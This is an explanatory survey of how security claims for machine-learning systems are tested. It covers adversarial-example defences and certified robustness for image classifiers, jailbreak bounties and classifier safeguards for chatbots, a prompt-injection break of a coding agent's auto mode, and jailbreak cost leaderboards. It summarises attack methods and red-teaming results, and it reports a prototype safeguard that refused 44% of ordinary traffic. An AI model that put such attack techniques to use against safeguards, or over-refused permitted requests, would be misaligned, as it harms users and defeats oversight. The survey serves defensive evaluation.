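Cyffers objects more to the conclusion some people draw, that if nobody knows how to choose ε, developers may as well use a method without one. Those methods come without a number, but their risk is no easier to estimate. Researchers who doubt them have to invent a new attack for each, which is slow work with little reward, and even a successful attack may not stop the claims of privacy. According to Cyffers, InstaHide's promoters went on advertising its privacy after the reconstruction. Cyffers would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims privacy without differential privacy.

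When only a large ε gives acceptable accuracy, Cyffers would still let developers use a differentially private algorithm, provided that they don't claim the full guarantee. Aerni and colleagues' comparison supports this advice. A tighter proof could also lower ε later without any change to the model. The heuristic defences have no proven limit to improve, and new attacks can only raise the estimate of how much they leak.

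## Image classifiers: broken defences and certified robustness

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong answer. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Hundreds of papers have since proposed defences. Most researchers supported their defence by showing that attacks on it had failed, and a smaller group offered proofs. Both groups often used the same test pictures and the same limits on the attacker, so their results are easy to compare.

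### Two bounds on one number

A digital picture is a list of numbers, each giving the brightness, from 0 to 255, of one colour at one point. In the most studied threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network and its defence, and may change every number by up to 8 levels, a limit written as ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. Researchers usually test defences on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 numbers.

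A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every change the attacker is permitted to make. Nobody can try all the changes, since each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can take up to 17 values. Attackers therefore use gradients, as developers do in training, but to adjust the picture so that the network's error increases. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly and 0% of them under attack.

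Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break the pictures that survived. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular picture alters the classifier's answer, so the share of pictures that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

The simplest way to compute a certificate is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range each pixel value could take after an attack, works out the range of every unit in the network's first layer, and continues layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can succeed. The ranges are too wide because the method doesn't account for units depending on the same pixels, which means they can't all reach their extremes at once. Exact methods exist, but in the worst case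 their running time grows exponentially with network size.

The two bounds can be very close, or even equal. For one small network from 2020, RobustBench lists a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 pictures undecided. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports 39.5% for both bounds for one network on 200 pictures, with changes of up to 2 levels, so the network's robust accuracy on those pictures is exactly 39.5%.

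Developers had trained both of these networks to be easy to verify. A more popular method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It reduces a lower bound on the worst error an attacker could cause, while certified training reduces an upper bound, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Adversarial training usually gives better accuracy, but verifiers can't certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). The only evidence that most defences work is therefore that attacks on them have failed.

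### Defences that only stopped the attack

One early defence, defensive distillation, trained a network on the probabilities that another network had produced. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. Earlier attacks that relied on gradients had failed because the defended network's confidence was so high that the computer rounded the gradients to zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by calculating gradients from the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

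Combining several weak defences did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations in which one component was meant to catch what another missed. Attacks designed for each combination defeated it with small changes to the picture. The same altered picture often fooled several detectors, so the components did not fail independently.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They left out two others that came with proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers who couldn't see the network. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's inventors had chosen.

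The defences obstructed gradients in three ways. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans the picture before it reaches the network. Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run did not reliably predict the next. A third group ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. In each case, adversarial examples still existed, but the inventors' attacks could not find them.

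Athalye and colleagues found ways around all three. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so an attacker can run the filter as normal but calculate the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. To get around randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six defences that they broke completely. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. An attack could in theory reduce that to zero as well, but imperfections in the defence made it fail in practice.

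They also listed five signs that an attack is not working properly. One is that it fails even with no limit on how much it may change the picture. An attacker with no limit can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so the success rate should be 100%. Anyone testing a defence can easily run this check as a positive control. Another sign is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

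Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, as Athalye and colleagues had already warned. Any one of the signs shows that the attack used to test a defence is weak, but the attack can also be weak when none of them appears.

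### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

In 2017 almost no researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. By 2020 nearly all did, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its developers had claimed. Most of the defences added no robustness.

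This time the attackers needed no new techniques. Many inventors had tested their defences with an adaptive attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own. Others had made their attacks too complicated. Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler ones, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails and then improve it. Some tests had a deeper problem. An attack searches for the picture that maximises some score, and in several tests even the highest possible score did not guarantee a wrong label, so more computing would not have helped.

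Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported on every defence they initially selected. The teams behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the team behind the thirteenth did not reply to the first message. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

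Inventors who break their own defence rarely submit it to a conference, so a published defence nearly always comes with failed attacks by its inventors, whether or not it is sound. Those failures therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1 and provide little evidence that the defence is sound.

### A standard attack and what it misses

A standard test that inventors can't tune in their favour avoids part of this problem. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no adjustment, including one that makes random changes without using gradients. The paper *RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than the original publications for almost every defence in a large study. A fixed test is feasible for images because simple algorithms that need little computation find adversarial examples far better than people do, whereas human experts still attack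 chatbots more successfully than automated methods do, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes.

A fixed attack also gives inventors something to overfit to, so the leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each defence by the lowest accuracy anyone has reached. In three entries, researchers added a component to a network that was already on the list:

| Added component | Original network under attack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
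|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2024), on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on the fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A neural ODE block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component appeared to make its network more robust when tested with AutoAttack alone, but under adaptive attack each network did slightly worse than it had without the component. The successful attacks used old ideas. The attack on MeanSparse used the substitute gradient that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018, and the attack on the neural ODE block included altered pictures that fooled the network without the block. The higher AutoAttack figures are still cited. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls the first MeanSparse network the most robust model and cites the 75.28%.

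Adversarial training has a much better record. Athalye and colleagues attacked a well-known version from 2018 and left it with 47% accuracy, consistent with its inventors' claims. RobustBench now lists that method at 44.04%, with a slightly higher limit on changes to the image. Years of stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points, while the same research reduced other defences' accuracy to nearly zero. Adversarial training doesn't interfere with gradients, so the attacks were working as intended when they failed, which makes their failure good evidence even without a proof.

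### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents the code of published defences and 1,000 images to alter. They counted a defence as broken if an agent cut accuracy to less than half its ordinary level. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. It is not larger because the team could get the code to run for only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had published it. Defences that won't run are hard to attack, so the lack of a successful attack on the others is little evidence that they work.

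In March 2025 the best single agent broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (about 21%), and attacks on the real code cost at most a few dollars per defence. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the final version of the paper that by July the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the exercises. Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper made little difference.

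The agents' failures are weak evidence for the defences that survived. In March 2025 the best agent on real code could not run 20 of the 51 as a simple function from picture to answer, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an obsolete version of one software library. The agents failed to get the code working before they could attack it. Even if every sound defence had survived, a 63% miss rate would reduce the odds that a surviving defence is breakable by only about a third. The true miss rate may be lower, because some of the 51 may be sound by this test, and AI models have improved greatly since 2025. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing ones, and proposed automated research of this kind as the minimum test for any defence.

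### From random noise to a worst-case guarantee

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for networks far too large for interval methods. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around any existing one. The new classifier adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each of many copies of the picture. It then labels each copy with the original classifier and returns the most common label. An attacker's change is much smaller than the noise, so it has little effect on which label is most common. Earlier researchers had proved a weaker guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy.

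This guarantee uses a different measure of change, the ℓ2 distance. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with the picture's numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could raise a single number from 0 to its maximum, or shift a thousand numbers by about 8 levels each.

Suppose the original classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p, where p is more than one half. The attacker shifts the picture by some change of length r. The noisy copies now scatter around the shifted picture, and the attacker wins if fewer than half of them come out as "cat". The proof finds the original classifier for which this shift does the most damage:

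1. The worst classifier answers "cat" on a region that contains a share p of the old noisy copies and as few as possible of the new ones. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift.
2. Only the noise in the direction of the shift matters now, and it follows a single bell curve. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. To contain a share p of the old copies, the region must extend a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture to the boundary.
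3. The attacker moves the centre of the noise a distance r towards the boundary. The share of copies labelled "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. This share is above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

No change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can therefore alter the smoothed classifier's answer. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius R is about 1.16. The proof makes no assumption about how the original classifier works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, when nothing is known about it except p, no larger radius is possible.

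Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies, then run the classifier on 100,000 fresh copies and compute a lower confidence bound on p. If all n fresh copies agree with the guess, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For n = 100,000 this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8, so even a classifier that answers "cat" for every picture gets a certified radius of only about 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, all agreeing, and 5σ about 24 million.

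Unlike ordinary safety tests, these trials support a claim about every change inside the radius, including the most damaging one, because the theorem limits how much any such change can affect the outcome of random trials. The evaluator also generates the noise, so the samples are independent and follow the distribution that the theorem assumes, which is seldom true of test prompts for a chatbot.

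At 99.9% confidence, up to one in a thousand certificates could still be wrong because of unlucky samples. A certificate also describes an ideal classifier that always finds the true majority label. The practical version estimates the majority from fewer samples and abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain.

Smoothing also costs accuracy. These are the best results that Cohen and colleagues obtained on ImageNet for each radius:

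| Certified radius | Correct label and certificate | Correct label on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of the picture. Newer systems therefore use a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to remove noise from each copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the denoiser's errors lower accuracy at larger radii, and that training the classifier to handle them helps. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level from picture to picture, because a level that works well for small radii works badly for large ones.

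### What a certificate leaves out

A radius of 1.16 does not cover the usual threat model for CIFAR-10, which allows an attacker to shift all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels, a change of length 1.74. On a typical ImageNet input with about 150,000 numbers, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the picture is less than one level per number. Rotating a picture slightly or putting a sticker on the object changes many numbers by far more. Limits on this kind of distance are convenient for proofs, but someone trying to fool a real camera has no reason to stay within them.

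A certificate can also cover a wrong label. It proves only that the label will stay the same under small changes to the picture, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have that mistake certified. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but it is an average over test pictures whose correct labels people already know. For a new picture, a user can't tell from the certificate whether the label is right.

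The 49% average that Cohen and colleagues reported is a statistical estimate from 500 ImageNet pictures, so it has a margin of error of about four percentage points and applies only to pictures of the same kind. The theorem covers every small change to a single picture, so each new picture needs its own certificate. In 2019, computing one took almost two minutes on one graphics processor.

Rounding, which most verifiers ignore, can make a certificate false. In a number format that neural networks commonly use, 16,777,216 plus 1 gives 16,777,216. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic therefore analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) to find violations of robustness certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presented a stronger attack,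 which finds misclassified pictures inside the certified radius of the original. As a remedy, it recommended interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the exact result.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that a certifier can produce false certificates even when a machine-checked proof has established that it is correct for exact arithmetic. The certificates rely on a bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. An attacker who controls the network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard limits. The paper provides a check that remains valid despite rounding in both the network's and the certifier's calculations.

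Rounding errors are probably a minor concern for an honest developer, because they are tiny and matter only when a picture lies almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. They matter more to a buyer who receives a network and its certificates from a dishonest supplier.

### Proved and attacked accuracy compared

For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, RobustBench gave the following figures in April 2026:

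| Network | Unaltered pictures | Proved | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | – | 0% |
| Certified training (2020) | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training (2024), ranked first | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |

The network in the last row still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June. The certified network in the table, SortNet, is a 2022 design that limits how fast the output can change. It reached a proved accuracy of about 40%, and about 55% accuracy on unaltered pictures. De Palma reports that methods of this kind still lead for changes this large.

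The gap between roughly 40% and 73.71% comes mostly from differences between the networks. Attacks on the certified network from 2020 lowered its accuracy almost to the level the proof guaranteed, so the proof was only slightly pessimistic. That network was much worse at recognising pictures. Researchers are now trying to combine the two approaches. De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, both use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for one that a verifier can handle. Both report better certified accuracy, though De Palma still finds a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

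Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures, an effect that papers seldom report. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit, the robust networks labelled 87.49% of unaltered pictures correctly on average, 7.59 percentage points less than the ordinary ones. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, the difference was 8.52 points. The top-ranked network is only about one point behind the undefended one in the table, but it is much larger and its developers used 300 million additional synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

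A developer choosing between a proved 40% and an unproved 73.71% would usually do better with the second. New attacks would have to remove more than 30 points to make the certified network the better choice, and the older version of adversarial training has lost about three points since 2018. The same reasoning would be reckless for a new type of defence that only its inventors have attacked, because losses of that size were routine among the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues examined.

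## Safeguards against chatbot misuse and what red-teaming showed

Researchers who test image classifiers can agree on how much an attacker may change a picture. Nobody has a comparable limit for chatbots, because users can type anything and ask for the same information in countless ways. So there is no proof that a chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the evidence that its safeguards work comes from failed attacks.

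A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot so that it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, although researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier.

### A bounty with no winner

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that adds two language models, called classifiers, to a chatbot. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off at any point. Anthropic's developers start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed (such as listing common medications) and what is not (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without safety training turns the rules into example questions and answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases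 and known jailbreaks, then train both classifiers on the result.

The safeguards are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues worry much less about a jailbreak that gets a single answer, because an amateur who wants to build a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't check whether they are right.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many it answered. Anthropic told them how the system was designed. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers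 had passed, and try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained more than six answers that met this standard. When the graders required full detail, the best report had five qualifying answers, and the best participant had six across all their reports.

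The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, too much to be useful as a product. A chatbot that refused everything would also have survived the bounty. Anthropic then built a version focused on chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. This version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5% in automated tests, but the bounty participants never attacked it.

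Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against weaker setups. By the half-detail standard, 0.5% succeeded against a model with both classifiers, about 14% against one with only safety training, and about 16% against one with no safeguards. The last figure is a positive control, and it is surprisingly low. The participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model mostly failed to give the forbidden information. The safeguards therefore cut success about thirtyfold, a smaller reduction than the 0.5% alone suggests.

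One report's apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited the error, as with the failures in the unverified parts of verified programs.

### The public challenge

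If each of the 183 active participants counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would find a universal jailbreak with about 26 hours of effort.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version of its jailbreak defense to the public, with eight questions as levels to pass. The top reward was $20,000, according to *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, a news summary. The Decoder reported that a participant passed all eight levels within six days, after all participants had spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages. By the end, four of 339 active participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

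One in 339 is 0.3%, and four in 339 is 1.2%. Both are below the 1.6% that the bounty had not ruled out, so the challenge did not contradict the earlier result. The bounty had been good evidence that few people could break the system in a few days of work, but not that nobody could. For a product with millions of users, a success rate of one in 339 would mean many successes, and one person can publish a working method for everyone else to use.

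Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected to the goal because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer with a simple model in which a weapon requires many steps and the attacker gets a detailed answer for each step with probability 0.6, the best participant's score. If every step needed a detailed answer, an attacker would get through ten steps only 0.6% of the time. But the model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't try again or look up missing steps in a textbook. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it is probably no more than that.

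Anthropic began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A redesigned version followed in January 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) added probes, which are small detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity, and classifiers that assess an exchange as a whole. They thank HackerOne participants, the British and American government AI testing institutes, and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

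Xander Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes the work of a British government team that had spent two years looking for universal jailbreaks, often in cooperation with the developers. The team broke every frontier model it tested, although attacks had become much harder. A week-long public bounty that ends without a winner is weak evidence of how a model would hold up against attackers like these, who have more practice, more time and no need to stop once they have done enough to win a reward.

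### One pipeline, two results

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested different attacks against the same defence to measure how much the attacker matters. They built a pipeline of input and output classifiers, like those that guard commercial chatbots, and tested it on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with catastrophic misuse. The attacks they tried first had a 0% success rate. An attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time, although the attackers could only send queries and see the results. Another version of it, developed without any access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time.

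The 0% and the 71% were measured on the same pipeline, so the difference comes entirely from the attack. The 33% matters because someone who prepares an attack elsewhere doesn't need to send the thousands of suspicious queries that developers can watch for in an account.

*The Attacker Moves Second* gives the same result on a larger scale. Its adaptive attacks overcame twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions to an AI agent that an attacker plants in a web page or file). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences for image classifiers had failed in much the same way.

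### 0.00% and 80%

Claude Code is a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer. In its Auto Mode, a classifier decides which commands can run, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

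The test is stronger evidence because Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. But the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well those attacks transferred to newer models rather than what an attacker could do after studying the newer models. The 720 attempts were also not independent, since they came from only 72 scenarios. Treating each attempt as independent would give an upper bound of 0.42% on the success rate, but counting only the scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4%.

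The test also couldn't show how much Auto Mode helps, because few attacks succeeded without it. Without Auto Mode, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, which is two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. A drop from two successes to none is too small to measure the safeguard's benefit. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. This shows that the attacks could work against some system, but not how often they would expose a weakness in Claude.

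Nineteen days after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He got the same product that customers use to run an attacker's code after an ordinary request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. Five runs are too few to distinguish 60% from 80%, but enough to show that the success rate for this attack was well above zero.

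The 0.00% result and Rehberger's result can both be correct, because the 0.00% concerned a kind of attack that Rehberger did not use. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that Auto Mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That description is reasonable, but it is hard to infer from a chart that shows 0.00%.

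Anthropic's announcement contains two other miss rates. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier let through 11% of planted dangerous commands (the testers approved 86%). In a set of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Both tests measured the classifier's decisions about dangerous actions, whereas the commissioned test measured the model and classifier together, so an attack also failed if the model ignored it.

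### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. The quantity it estimates depends on what counts as success, which requests the attackers make, and what resources and information they have. Two rates are comparable if the quantities behind them are comparable and each test measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies commonly compare rates whose underlying quantities are not comparable, a mistake like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

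Studies often differ in how many tries they allow. Some count a request as broken if any one of many attempts works, while others make a single attempt. Converting one rate to the other isn't simple. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to 10% of single attempts, but the first always answers the same tenth of requests harmfully and never the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of answering any request harmfully. After 20 independent tries per request, the share of requests broken is still 10% for the first chatbot but 88% for the second.

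Chouldechova and colleagues saw signs of this in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. The success rate of single attempts barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but its distribution across the prompts changed a great deal.

Accurate measurement is a separate problem, because the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful is often another language model and makes mistakes. Even a perfect judge would need a sound definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a study could define a harmful answer as any that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that without error. In Anthropic's bounty, the best report scored more than six questions under a half-detail standard and five under a full-detail standard.

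By these standards, the two STACK figures are a sound comparison of attacks because both come from tests of the same pipeline on the same set of requests. The 0.00% and 60–80% figures for Auto Mode are not comparable as rates. Rehberger's result refutes only the broader claim that outsiders can't take control of Claude Code in this mode.

### The price of a jailbreak

An attacker who automates jailbreak attempts needs only one to work, so what matters is how much it costs to find one, and FAR.AI reports that cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of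 five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks and graders, which removes most of the problems that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. People outside the field can also understand a price, because they can compare it with what a criminal or a terrorist group could spend.

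For the first two models, the average is simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also use a more careful formula, roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

The careful formula for the cost of breaking a model assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred. It also corrects for jailbreaks that are near copies of each other. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a simple average of $24. The careful formula gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the eight-request screen. By the simple average, Grok is cheapest to break in cyber, but by the careful formula, three other fields are cheaper. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues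 tried, so it deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

The figure of over $14,000 comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about three in every thousand could still work, and at that rate an attacker would have to try about 330 on average. Even if the average cost of success were exactly $14,000, an attacker would have about a one in ten chance of succeeding after spending $1,400. An organised group could also easily afford $14,000. The result is reassuring only if the true average cost is far above $14,000, which the test can't show.

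Some jailbreaks may also have gone uncounted because of grader errors. In a check against human labels, the grader missed 23.6% of successful attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count. In biology the grader missed a third, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. But the miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations reached 75% in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the undercount and argue that it doesn't affect the comparison between models.

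Two further limits matter most for the models that resisted the attacks. The price per attempt depends on what the developer charges, so a company could double its model's apparent security by doubling its prices. Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, because such attacks would have cost too much to run at this scale. They say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a test that excluded adaptive attacks, which had broken most of the defences in earlier studies. FAR.AI acknowledges this and calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

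### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A count of successes and failures also leaves out how close each attempt came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using that information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even when such an answer is too unlikely to appear in a few tries. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they sample more questions, and extrapolate to larger samples.

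In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in ten thousand chance, so the logarithm shrinks by a third. If the trend continues, the chance is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who only counted harmful answers to the first 1,000 questions would almost certainly have seen none.

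Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour for up to a thousand times more questions than they had tested. This improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. As with the attacks on weakened AES, near misses show how much margin is left. But the extrapolation assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. That may be true for ordinary users, but it isn't for someone searching for the one prompt that works, so the forecast is little help in predicting new jailbreaks.

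### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers can fairly reply that a misuse safeguard works if getting dangerous help takes more money, skill and risk than the people who want it can manage, even if some attacks still succeed. Most would-be attackers lack the skill and experience of Johann Rehberger or a government team with two years of practice. By this standard, the safeguards have improved a good deal. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on attacks of this kind for a decade, was "until recently fairly bearish" about such defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

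Developers can also repair a hosted chatbot after someone breaks its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. By contrast, fixing a broken encryption scheme doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already stored. A fix to a chatbot's safeguards can also stop attacks other than the ones that prompted it. After Apollo Research shared its successful attacks on Auto Mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

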